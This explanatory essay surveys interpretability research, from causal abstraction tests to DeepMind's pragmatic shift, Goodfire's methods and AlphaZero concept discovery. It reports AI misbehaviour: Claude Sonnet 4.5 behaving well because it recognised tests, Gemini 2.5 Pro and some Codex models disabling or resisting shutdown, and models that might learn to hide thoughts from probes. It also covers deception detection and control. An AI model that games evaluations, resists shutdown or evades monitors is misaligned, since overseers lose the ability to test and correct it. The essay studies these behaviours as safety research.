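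An interchange accuracy of 85% also does not mean that the algorithm explains 85% of the network, or that 85% of the network's ordinary answers are correct. *Inducing Causal Structure* describes a tiny network with two true-or-false inputs that gave the right output for all four combinations of them. The proposed algorithm predicted all four outputs but did not correctly describe how the network reached them. The algorithm had two internal variables, which makes 32 possible interchanges, and the network gave the predicted output on 26 of them, or 81.25%. Training the network on the interchanges raised its interchange accuracy to 100% without changing its ordinary answers.

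### Searching for a carry

In a real network, S may be spread over many neurons that also hold other information. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that swapping individual neurons assumes it isn't. For example, one neuron might equal S + U and another S − U, where U is an unrelated quantity. On the base input, S is 3 and U is 1, so the neurons read 4 and 2. On the source input, S is 9 and U is 2, so they read 11 and 7. Replacing just the first neuron gives 11 and 2, which changes S to 6.5 instead of 9 and also changes U to 4.5. The swap should instead replace the average of the two neurons, which is S, and keep the base input's difference between them. This gives 10 and 8, so S is now 9 and U is still 1.

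Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds such combinations automatically. It leaves the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of the activations, so that a variable spread over many neurons lines up with a few new axes. Researchers then swap the values on those axes and rotate back. Learning the rotation requires example pairs labelled with the answer the algorithm predicts after the swap. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses the method to test how language models compare two quantities, and reports that differences in number and in unit both influence their decisions.

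The search does not always succeed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model, from different stages of its later training, for the carry in four-digit addition. In 1,234 + 1,128, for example, the ones column carries a 1 to the tens, and the answer is 2,362. If the model stores that carry and the researchers replace it with a 0 from another problem, the answer should drop to 2,352. They used a variant of the search, by Wu and colleagues, that also learns how many axes to swap. They trained it on 1,024 pairs of problems, used another 256 to choose settings, and kept 64 for the final test.

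The method selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions in layer 7 to swap, but swapping them produced the predicted answer in only 1 of the 64 final pairs (1.6%) for one version and 8 (12.5%) for the other. The model may hold the carry somewhere else, or in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. It may also have no separate carry, since Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without one. The study at least shows that the method can fail, although other proofs and experiments suggest that causal tests are sometimes too easy to pass.

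### Where hypotheses come from

An interchange test needs a proposed algorithm, and the schoolbook one is only a guess. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend that once a network is complex enough, researchers study it the way biologists study an unfamiliar organism, even though people built the network. Biologists look for patterns in the organism's activity, divide what it does into smaller functions, work out which parts perform them, and manipulate those parts systematically.

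Kästner and Crook contrast this with what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy of explainable AI, which builds separate tools for particular users and situations. One such tool, LIME, shows which features of an input mattered most for a classification. Another shows how an input would have had to differ to produce another decision, which could help someone whose loan application a model has rejected. This second tool gives a causal explanation of a sort, because it shows what effect a change would have, but it deals only with changes to the input. Kästner and Crook argue that people also need to know how a system's parts work together to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

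One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons inside the model that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and similar mistakes easy to predict. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it.

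This is a good argument for looking inside the model. It is weaker support for their larger claim, that ensuring safety requires explaining how the whole system is organised, because here a single fact about some of CLIP's neurons was enough. They admit that their approach may take far more time and labour than the alternative.

### The view that the important causes lie in training

Biologists also study how an organism develops, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI should likewise investigate why models acquire their behaviour. If a network answers 12 after the swap, researchers learn something about how it adds, but not why training produced that method or whether another training run would produce it too. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one moment in training).

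Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others that tracked circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. The mechanisms stayed consistent, but the neurons involved changed considerably. A claim about a specific neuron may therefore describe an incidental feature of one model. This counts in favour of causal abstraction, in which the claim is about a variable such as S that could be represented by different neurons at different times.

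A model's training history can also explain parts that make no sense in the finished model. Researchers once had high hopes for neurons that respond to only one class of image, since these seemed easy to interpret. Later experiments showed that such neurons harm a network's performance. It was unclear why networks have these neurons at all until another group found that they are left over from an early stage of training.

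Researchers in developmental interpretability try to describe these stages mathematically. One of their main tools is the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a network's weights can change without making its performance worse. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is w². To keep the error below 0.01, the weight must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 makes that range ten times narrower. If the error is w⁴, the same change makes the range only about three times narrower, because the error curve is flatter at the bottom. In general, the volume of nearby weights whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It equals 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for a weight that has no effect. A low value means the network is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests.

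Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of small transformers and found that its changes coincided with identifiable stages in the models' development. George Wang and colleagues (2025) then estimated it for separate attention heads in a two-layer model. It followed similar curves in heads with similar functions, and the analysis led to a previously undocumented circuit for common word sequences. These results are encouraging, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far matched changes in the coefficient to stages only after training, and have not used it to predict a stage in advance.

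### An experiment on a training run

Like a successful probe, two changes that appear together in training do not establish a cause. Olsson and colleagues (2022) met this problem when they studied how language models learn to use earlier text, an ability known as in-context learning. After reading A B C A B, a model with this ability predicts C. Small transformers do this with two attention heads in successive layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C carries a record of B. The second, called an induction head, finds the token whose record matches the current B, which is C, and predicts that C will come next.

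To measure in-context learning, the researchers compared the model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should have lower error on the later token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this measure improved sharply, and induction heads formed in the same period. Removing an induction head after training would have shown that the finished model relied on it, but not that its formation had caused the improvement.

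Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine each token with the one before it. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they normally never do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is much stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect followed. However, Biderman and colleagues later reported that in-context learning can disappear again as training continues, and that models depend less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it.

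### Predicting and redirecting a training run

Biderman and colleagues want knowledge of training that people can act on. They would judge progress by whether researchers can forecast a model's properties before training ends, change course if a run goes badly, and eventually design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Their example of a good prediction comes from Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long and concluded that a moth with a tongue of that length must exist. Others found such a moth more than four decades later.

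AI researchers can already predict a model's average error well from its size and the computing power used to train it. Individual abilities are harder to predict because they can appear suddenly while the average error changes smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe a partial solution from Snell and colleagues (2024). Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Snell's team measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, which let them use small models to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

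Researchers have also tested predictions about memorisation. The Pythia team, which built a family of language models, predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but studies with better methods did. Predicting which particular passages a large model will memorise has proved harder. In 2023, Biderman and others tried to do this using smaller models and partly trained copies of the large one. The partly trained copies gave better predictions, but neither approach was good enough, and the problem remains open.

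Researchers have also had some success in changing what models learn. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. But they chose what to remove before training began. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when something goes wrong and then checks that the intervention worked.

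Biderman and colleagues recognise that success at prediction or design would not be enough for a scientific theory. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands, and still not know why either worked. The researchers regard these abilities as signs of growing understanding, and explanation as the goal.

Some people who work on safety object that waiting for a theory of training is impractical because companies are already deploying these systems. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but they think the field relies on them too much. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

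## Safety and practical use: interpretability as a means

People who need to act before there is a theory of training usually want interpretability for a particular task, such as finding out whether a model is safe to release or repairing one that misbehaves. They judge an explanation by what it lets people do, and many would switch to an easier method that worked as well. They disagree about how much understanding these tasks require. The most demanding task proposed so far is checking whether a model is deceiving its testers.

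### A brain scan for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei hoped for a check-up that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults in a new model, including a tendency to lie, a drive for power, and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, treat the problem with further training, and scan again, a process he compared to a doctor using MRI before and after prescribing a drug.

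Developers already test models by talking to them. Amodei thinks these conversations are worthwhile but can't show whether a model is deceitful, because a deceitful model would give false evidence. He compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. If a model gives 1,000 honest answers in testing, it may be honest, or it may lie only when it expects to get away with it. More answers of the same kind won't distinguish these two possibilities, but the model's activations might, since only a model that lies selectively needs to work out whether anyone is checking.

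When he wrote the essay, Amodei knew of no solid evidence that models deceive people or seek power outside somewhat artificial experiments. The worry rested on arguments about what training might reward. Some people found these arguments compelling and others found them laughable, and he sympathised with both groups. If the danger was real, he thought interpretability was the most likely source of clear evidence for it. But a scan that found nothing would mean little until the same scan had repeatedly found deliberately planted faults. Anthropic had begun testing this. One team gave a model a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams found the fault, some with help from interpretability tools.

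The scan also has to stay independent of training. Amodei likens it to a test set, which is data that developers hold back from training so they can check the result fairly. A model trained to produce good scans might learn to look healthy without being healthy, so he would be very hesitant to train production models this way. He also warns against consulting the scan too often during one production run, because each correction leaks a little information about the test into training. Suppose a scan misses a certain fault one time in ten, and developers make 20 versions of a model that all have it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A company that kept adjusting and scanning until a version passed would probably release a faulty model, so the comparison with a doctor who scans, treats and scans again should be used carefully.

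Amodei's dates suggest that powerful AI could arrive before interpretability is ready for it. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but he said he would bet on a dependable scan for very advanced models arriving within 5 to 10 years, which could mean as late as 2035. To gain time, he recommended export controls on chips, which he thought could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two. They could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready.

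By May 2026, Anthropic was describing its interpretability team's early work as mapping the mechanisms inside models, and its current work as applying its methods to real models, partly to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. That month it also announced Natural Language Autoencoders, for which it trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from the same month, yogesh quotes Anthropic's warning that the component that writes the text could add its own inferences and describe structure that isn't in the activations. A tool that sometimes does this can still help a careful researcher, but it is some way from detecting most problems reliably. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic has less than three months left, and on this evidence it seems more likely to miss the goal than to meet it.

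### Why the DeepMind team changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that progress had been disappointing, including the team's own. Models still pack many concepts into the same neurons, and when researchers disable one component, others compensate, which confounds the experiment. Current models also reason at length and use tools, so an answer can depend on long passages that the model itself wrote. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, and later decided that it had measured its progress with the wrong metrics.

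The models had changed too. Researchers had worried for years about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. By the end of that year they could study it in commercial models, along with hints of scheming and resistance to shutdown. They had also become better at making "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a particular fault. Because they know the fault, they can tell whether a method has found it.

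The DeepMind team concluded that it didn't need to understand a whole network to be useful, because several of the results that helped with safety came from very incomplete understanding. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive in two to five years. Leo Gao had concluded instead that uncertainty about future systems was a reason for researchers to pursue full understanding. The DeepMind team answers "Maybe" to its own question, "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but regards its new approach as a better way to make AGI go well.

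### Choosing and judging a project

The team begins with a problem it thinks researchers must solve before AGI arrives, and calls this the project's North Star. Since the systems it worries about don't exist yet, it looks for a proxy task on a current model. The researchers judge the proxy by asking whether success at it would persuade them that they had come closer to the North Star.

The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a steering vector for the model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to roughly 8%.

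The North Star here is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress the difference in a model that already shows it. The project also suited the researchers' skills, which the DeepMind team calls comparative advantage. More realistic tests would be the obvious remedy, but Sonnet 4.5 could recognise text written by language models, which ruled out most of the easy ways to make them. The researchers were used to changing activations, so they could do that instead. Their method was simple. It used a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

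The result is harder to judge than to produce, because the vector might also have carried concepts that cause bad behaviour, in which case the researchers would have caused the 8% themselves. The DeepMind team doubts this happened, but says anyone doing such work has to check for it.

When researchers try the simplest method first, they sometimes don't look inside the model at all. In one investigation, a team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time, and they ended the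 investigation. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

The team says it no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. The shutdown case partly supports this view. Reading a model's reasoning relies on the model's own account, so it would work less well on a model that was deliberately hiding its aims. The conclusion became fairly convincing when the researchers changed the instruction and the behaviour changed as they had predicted.

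When a project starts from curiosity, the team aims to explore freely for two weeks and then look for a proxy task that could confirm what it has found. If it can't find one, it recommends moving on or extending the exploration at most once, for a fixed period. It also wants to explore in settings that resemble future systems in important ways. This rules out toy networks, like the one in Nanda's study of modular addition, and very small language models, such as GPT-2 small, unless a project has an unusually good justification.

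For example, in a project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a language model before and after it had learned to reason at length. The two versions' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the later version goes back over its work. The earlier version could also backtrack decently when given the "Wait". This suggested that the training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the earlier version wrote the text and the later one only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the later version's performance.

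A proxy can also mislead. The team notes that a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A commenter on the post raised a similar problem with prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of a model's answer and let it continue. Prefilling is good at extracting secrets from current models, but the commenter expected it to work less well on models that have learned about it, and would therefore test methods on model organisms built to anticipate it. The reply was that a real model is preferable whenever it offers a good proxy, since artificial faults may have quirks that don't generalise.

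### Two scoreboards

yogesh thinks that this approach undermines itself. In his account, interpretability has two scoreboards. One records whether researchers have learned something about how a model works, and the other whether they have improved a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. The pragmatists want to keep both, but he expects the second to take over. Research on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting, yet it has to compete with prompting on results, so the projects that survive are those that won the comparison, whether or not they taught anyone anything. He would rather researchers committed to one aim or the other. For him, Natural Language Autoencoders risk failing on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text, and the text may report thoughts that the model never had.

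The rules in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* already allow for much of this. A project that offers a new method has to beat the alternatives, while the main requirement for one that offers understanding is a prediction that could turn out wrong. The hybrid model was a test of such a prediction, and so was a game in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The trap isn't built into the rules, then, but it could still appear in practice because a percentage is easier to compare than an insight. But yogesh gives only one detailed example, and the faults of Natural Language Autoencoders don't show that a metric has displaced any research aimed at understanding.

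The pragmatists insist that a correct prediction is not enough. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker points out that an insight can be true without being useful, and so asks for tests that also track a problem that matters. Richard, a commenter on the DeepMind post, objected to this, arguing that it is almost impossible to say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them, while considering only plans that might work within ten years.

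Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Richard answered that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, but he thought work without a principled aim may do harm as easily as good. Their disagreement is therefore partly about AI safety in general, and examples from the history of science won't resolve it.

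The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They argue for less because they think researchers already do too much of the work that appeals to them most. They describe Lindsey's team at Anthropic as an exception. It uses objective tasks mainly to confirm findings at the end of a project, and is wary of relying on them earlier. One project under Lindsey's supervision began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. They asked only afterward whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team attributes this success to good taste and early access to new models, which most researchers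 don't have.

Bau's story about Galileo partly supports each side. A Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass in 1608, and it sold well immediately. Galileo built a better one and showed it to the Venetian Senate, which doubled his salary because the instrument had military potential. He had already satisfied his funders when he turned it to the sky, but a rule requiring a use in advance would have given him no reason to do that.

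### Results that people can act on

Hadas Orgad and eleven co-authors wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* for researchers in every part of the field. Three of the co-authors (Barez, Saphra and Wallace) spoke at the 2025 workshop. The paper calls work actionable if its findings about a model guide decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. It grades actionability on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation, which is how well they have shown that the action helps. For example, the claim "This could inform safety research" scores low on both.

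Orgad and her co-authors rate Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John low on both of their scales, but they also say the field can't advance without such exploratory work. One of their examples is a 2021 paper by Geva and others, which proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the text retrieves associated information. The paper recommended no particular action, but other researchers used its idea to develop model editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a few weights. Orgad and her co-authors rate model editing highly on both scales. If everyone had demanded a practical result in 2021, model editing might have taken longer to develop.

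They nevertheless think that too little of the field's work gets this far. Journals and conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering", the opposite of the pressure yogesh fears. Even at the workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable. People outside the field cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit the papers with changing how they train, design or evaluate models.

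*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also objects to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. On a benchmark called AxBench, ordinary methods of steering a language model, such as prompting and fine-tuning, often did better than interpretability methods. The paper also reports successes. For example, Agia and others estimated how each demonstration in a robot's training data affected what the robot learned, and matched or beat the best previous results with 33% of the data. But a researcher who reserves the word "interpretability" for work on circuits might not count this technique, because it traces behaviour to training examples.

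An explanation must also suit the person who will act on it. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of influential pixels doesn't show. A developer can do little with the finding that layers 7 and 9 interact. Some safety researchers think interpretability should serve fewer users, because work that makes models more capable could increase the danger. Orgad et al. include both safety and performance as goals, so for them a finding that only made models faster would count as a success.

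Casper's *EIS II* (2023), part of a series on interpretability for engineers, made the complaint about separate grading earlier, through a parable about a real failure. In 2015, a Google image service often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice finds the neurons that seem responsible and supports her explanation with five kinds of evidence, but when someone edits the model accordingly, it labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people. He recommends better data and retraining, which mostly solves the problem.

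Casper concluded that "interpretability" is not an important category for an engineer, who should compare every method that helps with the task. The parable explains his position but is weak evidence for it, because he made up everything except the original failure and the gap in the data, including who would succeed. A reader pointed out that Google's real solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in almost every way, but which people sensibly judged by a gentler standard while the technology matured. This is a fair reason to keep funding a young method, but not to use it on a live problem when a simpler one works better.

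### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to build models by design, using what interpretability reveals about them, and has a commercial interest in the idea. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company already had several prominent customers when it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho compares the tools he hopes for to the ones programmers use to understand, debug and edit software. Before OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, expert testers had reported that the model felt "off". Ho believes a good debugger might have traced this impression to a cause before the release. He also says that success is not guaranteed.

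Thomas McGrath's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, February 2026) goes further and proposes intervening while a model is learning. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants to see what the model would learn from each training example and choose which of those lessons it keeps.

His example is a text that works through some basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts improves at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses the gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in its activations. It gives each feature a score:

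score = average over all tokens of a × (f · g)

where a is the feature's activity at a token, f is its direction in the activations and g is the gradient at that token. Suppose a text has two tokens, the pirate feature's activity is 2 and then 1, and f · g is 0.3 and then 0.6. The score is (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. A large score suggests that training on the text would affect the feature strongly. The real list included maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

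Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same habit another way. McGrath says that other algorithms succeed by "not fighting backprop", the procedure that computes gradients. He says Goodfire can so far control relatively simple behaviours. He admits that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as writing the same solutions in plain English, but claims that his method has the advantage of needing no extra data.

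Work outside the company provides some support for the general idea. In another project that the DeepMind team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. After several failures, they ablated the parts of the activations that represented unwanted concepts during training. McGrath cites this method as one of his inspirations.

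Amodei advised against training on interpretability results because a model may learn to hide what the tool detects. A 2026 forum discussion, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a bad thought, training may reward the model for having the same thought in a form the probe can't detect. The developers then have a worse model and no working probe. One participant wondered whether Goodfire avoids this by selecting parts of the gradient instead of punishing thoughts. Another replied that this would work only if the developers correctly understood every part, since the model would otherwise learn the unwanted lesson through the parts they didn't understand.

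A third participant, who expressed no opinion on Goodfire, thought the danger depends on the design. Human compassion seems to involve a reward that responds to what a person believes, because news of a friend's suffering affects us even when the friend is far away. Yet people don't generally lose their compassion as they age, so it may be possible to reward internal states without teaching a mind to evade the reward.

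McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail, but reports that a modified one has kept working. To reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), Goodfire rewarded a model according to a probe that read the activations of a frozen copy. The model could influence the copy's activations only by changing the text that the copy read. Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations and kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company selling the approach. It may also be weak evidence about deception, because researchers can check a model's statements against the facts and would probably notice if the probe stopped working, but they may have no such check on a hidden aim.

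McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the test stays independent. Sparse autoencoders and other methods that need little compute could guide the training, while slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, could examine it before release. He calls this hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. But the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one of them might evade others too.

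## People and AI learning from each other

Before Thomas McGrath worked on choosing what models learn, he was part of a Google DeepMind project to help people learn from a model. He and his colleagues looked for ideas that a chess program had discovered by itself, then tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world. They thought interpretability should add to what people know.

Been Kim, who also worked on the project, explains this view with two overlapping circles. M contains what machines know and H contains what people know, including both concepts and the abilities that depend on them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, complain that most interpretability research has tried to force M into the overlap, with limited success. They are more interested in the part of M outside H.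 Their example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, people still don't understand the general idea behind it.

Knowledge can pass between people and machines in either direction. According to one attendee's account of her opening talk at the 2025 workshop, Kim uses "interpretability" for bringing machine knowledge to people, and "controllability" for bringing a machine's representations closer to human understanding. Much of the work on AI alignment belongs under controllability. Interpretability work succeeds when a person learns something, and controllability work succeeds when a model does what people mean. Neither requires people and machines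 to know the same things, so measuring how similar their knowledge is remains a separate problem. In *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kim described her ultimate goal as a language that would let people learn from AI and be inspired by it.

In *Human–AI Coevolution*, Li, Yu and colleagues use the title phrase for something broader than people and AI learning from each other. They argue that people must develop their own abilities as AI advances, both as a goal in itself and as a means to better AI. They sort 218 works by how much of a task people hand over to AI, so the paper is more about how people use AI than about its internals.

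### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022), found that probes could still detect many human chess concepts in its network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that people didn't already have.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these judgements to explore how the game might continue. It ends with one preferred line of play and many that it considered worse. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that this concept corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. They therefore looked for a vector v that satisfied

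v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one. Suppose a vector gives the preferred line scores of 2, 4 and 5 over three moves, and the worse line 2, 3 and 1. It passes at every step, so it may represent something the preferred plan gains, such as more active pieces. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

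Many vectors could pass, so the method selects the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. Taken literally, this rule would select a vector of all zeros, so a working version needs another condition to exclude it. The researchers also compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, which made a meaningless vector less likely to pass by luck.

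*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, first tests the method on concepts that people had already labelled. It reports that the vectors passed the test on 99% of new examples for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish. Adding the vector for a strategic theme to AlphaZero's activations could also help it solve puzzles on that theme. This suggests that AlphaZero uses such directions, at least for familiar concepts.

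The researchers searched for unfamiliar chess concepts using positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points in Elo, the standard rating of chess strength. Most of the resulting concept vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where the concept seems to motivate AlphaZero's plan. They used an earlier copy of AlphaZero as the student, one that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain didn't come merely from copying a stronger player. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

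The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from either set:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

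A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, with both represented by AlphaZero's own network. It doesn't prove that no player has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since any complex chess idea will resemble some familiar one.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

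| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, and still have the better position. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

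Teaching was less successful for other concepts, including one that favoured gaining space over winning back material. In the earlier version of their paper, Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but rejected its move in a later puzzle. They concluded that the player had not learned the concept. Across all 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

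The results are encouraging but uncertain, because they rest on only 103 answers from four people. If we treat each puzzle as an independent trial, the 95% range for the true gain is about 4 to 40 points. Schut and colleagues report that players solved on average 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might shift that average) of 0.12. But gains on eight concepts and losses on two imply a standard error above 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than they report. They also report a 6% gain for the fourth player, but their counts give 9 points.

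After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the players may also have learned, more generally, to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped rule it out. The researchers made that comparison with the student network but not with people, and they describe the human study as a proof of concept.

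The researchers also can't say exactly what they taught. In another puzzle for the bishop concept, White pushes a pawn from in front of its own king, and the researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. A graph of how the new concept relates to labelled ones links it most strongly to space and recapturing pieces, which is suggestive but far from a definition. A player may therefore have gained an ability that neither the player nor the researchers can explain.

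### From chess to biology

Chess is a convenient place to start learning from AI because strong programs can check whether a move is good, whereas someone has to test a new scientific idea empirically. Goodfire nevertheless expects extracting insights from models trained on vast data to become one of the main ways of doing science. It has applied its tools to Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, and recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations.

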